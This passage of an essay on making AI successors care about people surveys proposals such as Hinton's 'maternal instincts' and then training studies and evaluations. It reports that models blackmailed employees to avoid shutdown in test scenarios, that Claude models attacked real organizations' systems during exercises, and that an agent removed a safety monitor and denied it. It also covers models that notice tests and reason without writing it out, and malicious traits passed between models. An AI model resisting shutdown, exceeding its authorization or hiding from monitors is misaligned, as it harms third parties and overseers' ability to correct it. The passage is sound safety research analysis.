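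A loving AI wouldn't grant every wish. Abe may love Bea and still refuse to buy her the house by the sea she wants because he thinks it would be bad for her. A loving AI also wouldn't help one person hurt another, because it would love everyone equally. If a hermit and a hedge fund manager wanted incompatible societies, it could give each of them part of the planet. Prinzing also argues that love limits what one may do to people for the benefit of others. For example, someone who killed a healthy man to save five patients with his organs could hardly claim to have loved him.

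The proposal is more specific than most about what the AI should care about, but it leaves some of the hardest questions open. Prinzing isn't sure whether the AI should love fetuses and animals, since it might then stop people from having abortions or eating meat. He suggests letting it discover who counts as a person. He also mentions a religious zealot who converts people by force and sincerely believes this is good for them. He expects a superintelligence to have better-informed views about well-being than the zealot, but people would have to trust the AI about that.

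He counts it as an advantage that an AI could learn from real loving relationships. These are good examples of how to treat a friend or a daughter, but the AI would have no example of how to love 8 billion people equally while controlling everything they depend on, because nobody has ever done that.

Prinzing calls his approach non-technical and assumes that the AI already understands concepts such as love. That assumption seems more plausible than it did when he presented the idea in 2017, because language models now have a detailed understanding of how people use the word "love". But he also writes of "instructing" the AI to love humanity, which might produce an AI that obeys rather than one that cares.

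### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He doesn't think people can control such an AI by force, so he looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The only example he knows of is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Fortune (2026) later summarized the idea as engineering models that want to protect people rather than gain power over them.

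Hinton also argued that such care would last, because most AI mothers wouldn't want people to die and so wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct. He developed this argument in a December 2025 interview with Zhao, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that most human mothers would never turn off their maternal instincts, even if doing so made life easier, because they know that their child would suffer. Zhao (2025) reports that he expected the same of an AI that could rewrite its own code.

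This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation applied to care. It is a good argument that an AI that already cares would keep caring, but it provides no way to create that care, and a distorted version would last just as well. Hinton's word "most" also matters, because even if each of 1,000 AIs independently had a 99 percent chance of keeping the instinct, the chance that all kept it would be about 1 in 23,000. The others might be able to restrain the few that lost it, unless losing it had given those few an advantage.

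By October 2026 Hinton was questioning whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would persist if it changed its own code. He raised the question at a festival in Tenerife, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He still thinks they have to try, and that otherwise "we're toast".

A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It can make her get up at night, but it has no say in how she feeds it or which doctor she trusts. In the middle of the twentieth century, many loving parents followed medical advice to put their babies to sleep face down, which researchers later found increased the risk of sudden death. The babies couldn't have corrected this mistake and had to rely on other adults to do it, but there would be no other adults to correct an AI successor.

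Hinton has said that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother" (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). But if an AI mother's care were slightly wrong, people would want to be able to fire her. Hinton doesn't expect even a kind AI to leave people in charge. He told the *Atlantic*, in the interview Ma reported on, that an AI so much smarter than people would often take control from them simply to get things done.

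He hasn't said whom the AI would treat as its baby. In nature, a mother favors her own young and may attack strangers who come near them. An AI with such an instinct might favor one company's customers or one country's citizens and defend them against everybody else. It might even favor the AIs it built, which would be its offspring in a more literal sense than people are.

He also hasn't said what kind of training would produce the instinct. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), he said in Las Vegas that it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically, but that researchers had to work on it. He has since restated the proposal, changing the setting more than the content. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) introduces his Tenerife proposal as a choice between an obedient assistant and something like a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby.

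### Missing hormones and doubtful instincts

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, in Boran's summary, that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. At best a machine can simulate caring, and Boran adds that simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a reply excerpted on the site Briefly, agrees with Thagard but holds that missing chemistry is only part of the problem, because simulated emotion is strategic.

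Thagard is right that something has to cause care, and in mice the cause is very specific, but that doesn't rule out a different cause in a machine. Having another's welfare as a final goal depends on what an agent pursues, and an agent might pursue people's welfare without any warm feeling, as a conscientious doctor looks after a patient she dislikes. The worry about incentives is more serious, because an AI that had learned to seem caring for the reward might stop once it had enough power. But that worry is about which goal the AI learned, and a machine with artificial hormones could also learn the wrong one.

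Other critics object to the image of the mother. Boran calls it sexist, whatever Hinton intended, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Hinton could meet most of this objection by speaking of parents instead of mothers. But that would not address Harrison Dupré's point, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, that many women feel no immediate connection with their newborns. Research suggests that the bond often develops over time, so there may be no ready-made instinct to copy, at least in humans.

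Hinton mentioned that mothers look after babies partly because of social pressure. Relatives, neighbors and courts can pressure a human parent, but nobody would be able to do that to an AI successor.

Boran wants governance and accountability instead of AI mothers. She cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who answered Hinton by calling for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. These are good reasons not to let an AI take control, but they don't help with making a successor care if people fail to prevent one.

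### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes starts from the mechanism that Thagard finds missing. He studies how to make AI safe if it learns roughly as a brain does, and he divides the brain into two systems. One learns concepts, skills and plans from experience. The other, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives that steer the learning by making some things feel good and others bad. Under his proposal, researchers would work out how the drives behind human compassion and morality operate, then build equivalents into an AI while trying to leave out the drives behind spite, rage and the desire for power.

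These drives would give the AI a motive to help people, which the concept of altruism alone would not. The AI would form its own goals as it learned about the world, so its designers wouldn't know those goals in advance. They would trust the goals because a similar process leads people to behave altruistically, at least some of the time.

This plan is more specific than Hinton's or Prinzing's about where the training signal would come from, but researchers don't yet understand the drives well enough to copy them. Byrnes thinks they may have to settle for copying the 20 percent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 percent of human social behavior. They might also find it impossible to separate some of the unpleasant drives from the pleasant ones.

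An AI would probably have no human body or childhood, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person has real ones. People then couldn't rely on their own behavior to predict the AI's, as they could if it were like a human in every respect. Its designers would need a detailed theory of how inborn drives and experience combine to form a conscience, and no such theory exists.

Even a perfect copy of human social instincts would not guarantee a safe AI. Most tyrants were presumably born with the usual instincts, and they had far less power than an AI successor would have. Byrnes also expects competition to favor ruthless AIs over generous ones. He doesn't know whether his plan is feasible, and he wants researchers to pursue it alongside attempts to set an AI's goals more directly.

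### Raising an AI like a child

An AI with suitable drives would also need suitable experience. Byrnes thinks that raising it in a loving human family would probably work but might take too long. If it could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but 20 years with a family would still take 20 years, so developers who skipped the family would finish first. He suggests that an AI might learn much of what it needs by watching videos of people.

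Some people hope that a loving upbringing would be enough without built-in human drives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on their book's website, that upbringing works on children because human brains come prepared to respond to it in particular ways. The Soviet Union tried to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man and failed, even though its pupils had human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would be much less likely to react as its teachers hoped. They add that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great affection, and some of these animals later mauled people.

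These examples are strong evidence against relying on upbringing alone. They apply less clearly to language models, which have already learned human concepts and may respond to lessons in kindness in partly human ways. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that imitating a trait isn't the same as having it, since an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk.

But an AI that could imitate a chess champion in every position would be as good as the champion. Kindness resembles chess because much of it consists of what one does, though people also expect something behind the behavior, as they do with drunkenness. A perfect imitation of kindness would be enough to keep the people in a successor's care safe and well treated. However, it would have to remain perfect in situations that no kind person had ever faced, where the AI would have nobody to imitate.

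In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that people already face an alignment problem in every generation. Caregivers pass on their values to new intelligent beings, who can then change or reject them. She thinks this freedom is valuable because each generation meets a somewhat different world and needs to adapt. If truly autonomous AIs ever exist, she argues, people will have to care for them and help them create their own goals.

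Human societies can allow this freedom because no child is much stronger than everyone else. If one grows up cruel, millions of others can restrain him. A successor that rejected what its makers taught it would face no such restraint, so Gopnik's approach seems safer for AIs that share a world with many equals than for a single AI that takes control. His approach also conflicts with value transfer, which requires at least some values to last.

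### Care that leaves people able to care

Gopnik's account of good parenting is more useful as a standard for how a successor should treat people. She writes that a parent turns a creature who can't make its own decisions into one who can. Parents extend their own interests to include the child's, rather than acting as part of a bargain. Hinton's picture falls short of this standard because the humans he casts as babies never grow up. A mother who kept a healthy son dependent on her well into adulthood would be a bad mother, however tenderly she cared for him.

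Lehman bases a design on a similar standard in *Machine Love* (2023). He treats love as the practical skill of supporting other people's growth, so a machine wouldn't have to feel affection or pretend to. He takes the elements of love from the psychologist Erich Fromm: care for the other person, the ability and desire to respond to them, respect for their autonomy, and a deepening knowledge of them.

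Lehman built a simulated world to show how present systems fall short. In it, a person wanders over a grid looking for ways to meet five needs, from shelter to self-fulfillment. Each useful square has a salience, which determines how strongly it attracts the person, and a rate at which it satisfies a need. In a supportive world, the most attractive squares are also the most satisfying. An adversarial world adds squares that attract strongly but satisfy slowly, as a social media feed may do for a lonely person.

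Suppose a lonely person needs 20 units of company. Friends provide 10 units an hour and the feed provides 1, but the feed is more attractive, so the person spends 20 hours on it instead of 2 hours with friends. A system that measures what people want by hours of use will score the feed ten times higher than friends. If the need for company also grows by 1 unit an hour, the feed will never meet it.

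A better training signal would need a richer account of what is good for people than their choices provide. Lehman has tried using language models to apply psychological ideas in his simulated world, and regards the results as a proof of concept. But people disagree about what human flourishing is, and an AI that followed a mistaken theory of it could act like an overbearing parent.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that AI could also damage people's own ability to care. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of enfeeblement, in which people forget how to run their civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse, a philosopher, thinks they could lose something more basic. On his view, caring about anything depends on four skills, which people keep only by practicing them:

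- letting something unexpected strike them as important
- putting a vague concern into words
- committing themselves to a person or project without knowing how it will turn out
- making requests and promises, and repairing the damage when a promise fails.

If an AI chose people's partners, drafted their difficult letters, removed every risk and handled every arrangement, they would have few chances to practice these skills. Rousse wants designers to move "from catering to caring" and to ask whether each system supports the skills or replaces them.

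If he is right, nobody can give an AI a complete account of human values in advance, because people partly create their values by caring about things. A successor could learn everything that people wanted in 2030, supply it forever, and leave them with nothing new to want. They would be alive, comfortable and never neglected, but less and less would matter to them.

Rousse's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure whether help from AI weakens the skills he describes. Washing machines and calculators took over much work without making people indifferent to life. An AI successor would be a harder test because it could do everything that people now need one another for.

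His standard would also be hard to use as a training signal. An AI rewarded for keeping people capable might refuse help they badly needed because it judged that the struggle was good for them. Parents make this judgment case by case, and will let a child fall off a bicycle but not off a roof. An AI successor would have to make the same judgment about diseases, wars and marriages, for people who disagreed about which of these they should be left to handle themselves.

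Rousse adds that care is not always good, since drug cartels care about their work too. He argues that ethical care also has to respect autonomy and avoid domination. A being that controlled the future could do that only by choosing to leave much of its power unused.

### Targets and methods

A method for value transfer would tell developers what to train, how to reward it, and which results would show that the method had failed. Hinton and Prinzing only name targets, and Prinzing's is better defined. Coherent extrapolated volition is a more elaborate target, with a rule for what to do when people disagree. Lehman has working experiments, but he aims to improve systems that people can still switch off. Byrnes has a research plan that could become a method if neuroscientists work out the relevant drives and developers build the brainlike AI he designed it for.

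Checking and correction are the least developed parts of all these proposals. None includes a test that could distinguish care from a good imitation in an AI more intelligent than its examiners, and none gives people a reliable way to correct a successor whose care was slightly wrong. Until both exist, it would be reckless to hand over control because an AI seemed to love people. Developers can still try to instill care in weaker systems, where they can discover that they have failed without disastrous results.

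## Whether taught values hold in today's models

The clearest early cases of a system learning the wrong goal came from video games. In experiments published in 2021 and 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent became very good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

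Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its trainers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, so the reward itself was correct. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the first goal over the second.

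A DeepMind team led by Rohin Shah reported a similar failure in 2022. Their agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When the team swapped in a partner that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points. An AI that learned kindness by copying kind people might likewise copy unkind people if it were placed among them.

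These agents had no language, so nobody could tell them what the coin was for. Developers can explain to a language model what they want and why, and in 2026 four teams tested how much this helps.

### Reading about good machines

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing more like them. Some developers add a stage between the two, called midtraining, in which they train the model on a smaller amount of selected text.

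Web text includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AIs described in their training text. They trained four small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most mentions of AI removed. For the other two, the team added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

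The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad action to choose between. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help an AI pursue almost any goal. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations like those in the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
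|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent is the most useful result, because the team had written no documents about those situations. The rise from 45 to 51 percent is harder to interpret. The team presented the answers in both orders, so a model that picked at random or always picked the first answer would choose the bad action half the time. The documents about bad AIs may have made the model less able to tell the actions apart rather than more inclined to misbehave.

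All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect therefore lasted through at least this much further training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the process produced most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method without retraining a model from scratch.

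But these models only picked answers. A model could learn from its training text that good AIs accept shutdown, pick that answer on a test, and still resist shutdown when it had a task to finish.

### Teaching the reasons

In May 2026, a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested training models on documents that explain why they should hold their values. In the simplest experiment, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team trained two identical models on different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. The team then trained both models on the preferences themselves. Afterward, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy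 questions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas unrelated to cheese, such as art and fashion.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behavior is compatible with any set of wants. The cheese experiment shows something similar in training, since models trained on the same examples of behavior learned different values depending on the text they were trained on first. Developers can therefore influence a model's values by choosing that earlier text, an option Langosco and colleagues didn't have. If developers train a model only on examples of kind behavior, the reasons it learns for that behavior will depend on whatever else it was trained on.

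Li's team then tested scenarios in which an AI agent learns that people are about to shut it down and can resist by blackmail, spying or stealing data. Training on the explanations first reduced the average rate of such behavior from 54 to 7 percent in one model, Qwen3-32B, and from 68 to 5 percent in another, Qwen2.5-32B. A rival method from OpenAI reduced the rates to 14 and 48 percent. The documents had to explicitly present the desired behavior as a consequence of the value, and mentioning both in the same text was not enough.

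Models that had learned only a list of rules tended to reinterpret them. Some argued that a rule telling them to prevent irreversible actions covered their own deletion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar distortion in a mind with a slight preference for human welfare, because a stronger motive would determine how it interprets that preference. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced such reinterpretation. But Li's team studied only one kind of misbehavior, and they didn't test whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward.

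In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude models. In one test, an AI reads a company's invented emails and discovers that the employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair. The AI can keep itself running by blackmailing him. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to 3 percent. It fell to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material.

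Training on another set of conversations achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, the AI advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and faced no such temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of its character, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

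Training the model to advise others also changed its own behavior, which is notable because people often give better advice than they follow. The model must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But the tests don't show whether it had come to care about the people involved or had only formed a clearer picture of how an AI called Claude behaves.

Two details suggest that the picture matters at least somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models that had read about Claude's intended character also answered differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think". Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and much better behaved model. A value counts as transferred only if the system keeps it outside the role in which it learned it.

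The study also shows that a good test score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

### A lesson that did not carry over

A less encouraging result came in March 2026 from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The researchers trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. One copy read 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written about good AIs, another read as many about bad AIs, and the third read neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

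On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversations closer to real use, the copy that had read about good AIs mostly did no better than the one that had read about bad AIs. The researchers also tested the copies as agents, for instance by giving them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did about equally well.

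One of the conversation tests comes close to measuring care, because it scores models on sustained concern for human well-being in cases with difficult trade-offs. Both kinds of document improved the score, and those about bad AIs improved it more. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation. They suggest that reading about AI misbehavior of any kind might make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it later learns good behavior faster. If so, the documents did not work by giving the model examples of good character to copy.

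### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both found an effect on questions close to the documents. In OpenAI's study, the copy trained on documents about good AIs also behaved better on a version of the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues got their main results on tests of this kind. The studies disagree mostly about how much further the effect extends, and at least three differences between them might explain why.

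The documents that OpenAI used describe various AIs choosing a good action in a particular scenario, while those of Kutasov and colleagues explain principles at length, often refer to Claude by name, and include stories that describe what the AI is thinking as it decides. The amount of text probably matters less than these differences in content. The advice conversations came to about 3 million tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI used about 340 million.

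The studies also differed in the training that came afterwards. OpenAI rewarded its model for correct answers in mathematics and code, which did little to reinforce what it had learned about treating people well. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their improvements would last through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, and they did. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Commercial models are trained with reinforcement learning for both capabilities and harmlessness, and Kutasov and colleagues note that the kind aimed at capabilities is growing rapidly.

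The teams also used different models, and none changed one factor at a time. Someone could do that by training OpenAI's model on the advice conversations and then on the same mathematics and coding exercises. If the improvement disappeared, ordinary training for competence would be undoing what the model had learned about how to treat people. If it lasted, the documents were probably the problem.

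Developers can make some improvements carry over to new situations once they know what they are trying to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But the agents needed an existing test for each fault to measure their progress, and nobody has such a test for care in an AI that runs the world.

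### What the companies ask for

OpenAI now lists care as one of five values it wants its models to have. The others are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and human agency. These five values have been in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

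A good accountant can show this kind of care, attending to a client's situation and getting the figures right, without having the client's welfare as a final goal. OpenAI seems to have left that goal out deliberately. In an account of its approach written before the October version, it said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale.

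In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that OpenAI cut back whole sections that had told the model to love humanity and to be curious. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did this as part of removing guidance on style, and he objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. People have hoped for much the same two qualities in AI successors, so the cuts suggest that OpenAI doesn't want to rely on those hopes.

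OpenAI's choice makes sense for an AI that people can direct and correct. The new Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, as an overbearing parent would. But a successor would have no one above it to give instructions. Faithfulness to human intent could still guide it if it kept asking people what they wanted, but it would need its own reason to do so.

Anthropic puts more weight on character than OpenAI does. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell explain in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2026) that Anthropic wrote a 20,000-word constitution describing the values, character and ethics it wants Claude to have, and uses the document directly in training. Mowshowitz similarly describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and the constitution as an appeal to virtue. If the constitution works, Claude would be better prepared for situations that its instructions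 don't cover.

Neither document is evidence of what the models are like. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required finding data hidden in a simulated network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because the exercises had been set up wrongly.

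Anthropic first explained the incidents as honest mistakes, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a closer look, it withdrew this explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish it.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of the original evidence, were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could notice the danger, but having a task to finish seems to have made it less likely to do so.

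Other models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

A separate incident bears more directly on care. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model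 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to this.

Mythos 5 could say who would get hurt and proceed anyway, like the mice that could find a pup but didn't look after it. Any concern it had for those people was too weak to stop it from finishing an exercise that mattered to nobody. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will come to care about people by learning to understand them.

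The incidents are also less alarming because Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had any goal beyond completing the exercise, or that they tried to hide what they had done. The models behaved more like the CoinRun agent than like a system concealing its own aims. In most exercises a model cannot harm anyone outside the exercise, so ruthless and careful solutions earn the same score. This may partly explain the incidents, but Anthropic found no single cause. If the exercises had rewarded biased reasoning directly, it should have become more common during training, but it did not.

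Newer models behave better, but still not well. In a recreation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may explain some of the improvement.

Its tests before release gave no warning of any of this, and had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

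This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who reported that some methods carried over much further than others and that they couldn't rule out failures beyond their tests. Advice about dilemmas taught Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail people, but a later Claude model, Mythos 5, still treated real companies as part of a game. A model can recognize blackmail as an ethical question, but Mythos 5 was solving a puzzle and may not have treated the harm as one.

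### Models that notice the test

All evidence from tests is weaker if models can tell they are being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic found a misalignment rate of zero when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had realized it was being tested.

Newer models notice more often that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and, in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

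Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 40 percent of tests, its developers will measure a misbehavior rate of 3 percent. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognizes 90 percent of tests, they will measure 0.5 percent. The successor will seem six times safer, even though it misbehaves just as often outside tests.

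Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may do things to them that it would never do to real people, as a kind person may be ruthless in a video game. In Anthropic's recreation of the worst incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right, so their behavior may exaggerate the danger. But the earlier models had also stated that they were in a simulation while they were attacking real companies. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the scenario is not real.

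Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep their models from behaving differently when they suspect a test. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and says it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. In its new Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. If a model fully absorbed this guidance, its test results would be trustworthy again, but developers would have to test the model to find out whether it had.

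According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better in their recreations because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. The training studies face the same problem. OpenAI's researchers point out that reading thousands of documents about AIs in suspicious situations might teach a model to recognize such situations instead of to behave better. The blackmail scenarios are especially open to this problem because an email about an affair arriving just before a shutdown resembles the plot of a story.

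Researchers can look for the awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The main alternative is to read a model's internal activity, and Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward such methods. For Mythos 5, these methods gave only weak evidence that the model's writing sometimes differed from its internal state.

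### Conduct with more power

Even if a model never noticed it was being tested, the tests would only show how it behaves with the options it has now. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, but its good behavior has to carry over to the dangerous ones, where they can't safely observe a failure.

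The post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares teaching a model values to training a system to recognize forks. Recognizing a new fork of a similar design is easy. Recognizing a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder. Training a chatbot and hoping it will know how to run the world is closer to the harder case, but most current tests are closer to the easy one.

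A kind chatbot has to answer one person politely and avoid a known list of harms, while a kind ruler has to decide how much land people get, whose wishes count when they conflict, and whether to change people who are unhappy. Today's models have given opinions on such questions but have never had to settle one. Their developers also notice complaints and retrain them, so the models have had little opportunity to show what they would do if nobody could object.

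Good conduct is also useful to almost any AI that people can still switch off. Say an AI is judged equally likely to care about people or to be pretending. If a pretender had a 1% chance of slipping up on each test, 1,000 tests without a slip would almost rule out pretense. But if a pretender never slipped, both kinds of AI would pass every test, and even a million passes would leave the odds unchanged. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of care in a capable model than in a clumsy one, and a successor would be far more capable than any model tested so far.

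Today's models are probably not skillfully hiding their aims until they have more power. A model doing that would have had good reason not to attack real companies during an exercise that its makers could review afterwards. Their good behavior is thus more likely to reflect real habits, though perhaps narrow ones. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, goes further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), where he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want after ideal reflection, he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models.

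The post *Returning to ARC* gives one reason for that worry. Even people optimistic about removing AIs' incentives to seize power, or about monitoring them, typically expect these methods to stop working once humans can't recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and because the methods depend on the same human ability, they may fail at about the same time.

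Developers could learn a little more by giving a model wider powers in small steps, such as a larger budget or fewer approvals, and watching whether it treats people worse as its options grow. The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 were an accidental trial of this kind, because the models had unintended internet access and ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. If a model did well at every step, that would justify some trust in it at the next one, but the step to controlling everything would still be far larger than any before it.

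## Experiments in which one model shapes another

AI companies already train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so researchers can begin to test Hanson's prediction that AIs will pass human traits on to the AIs they help build.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up another's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it continue sequences of whole numbers, and trained a "student" model on the results. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named the owl.

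They also used teachers that gave malicious answers. Students that were trained only on these teachers' numbers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

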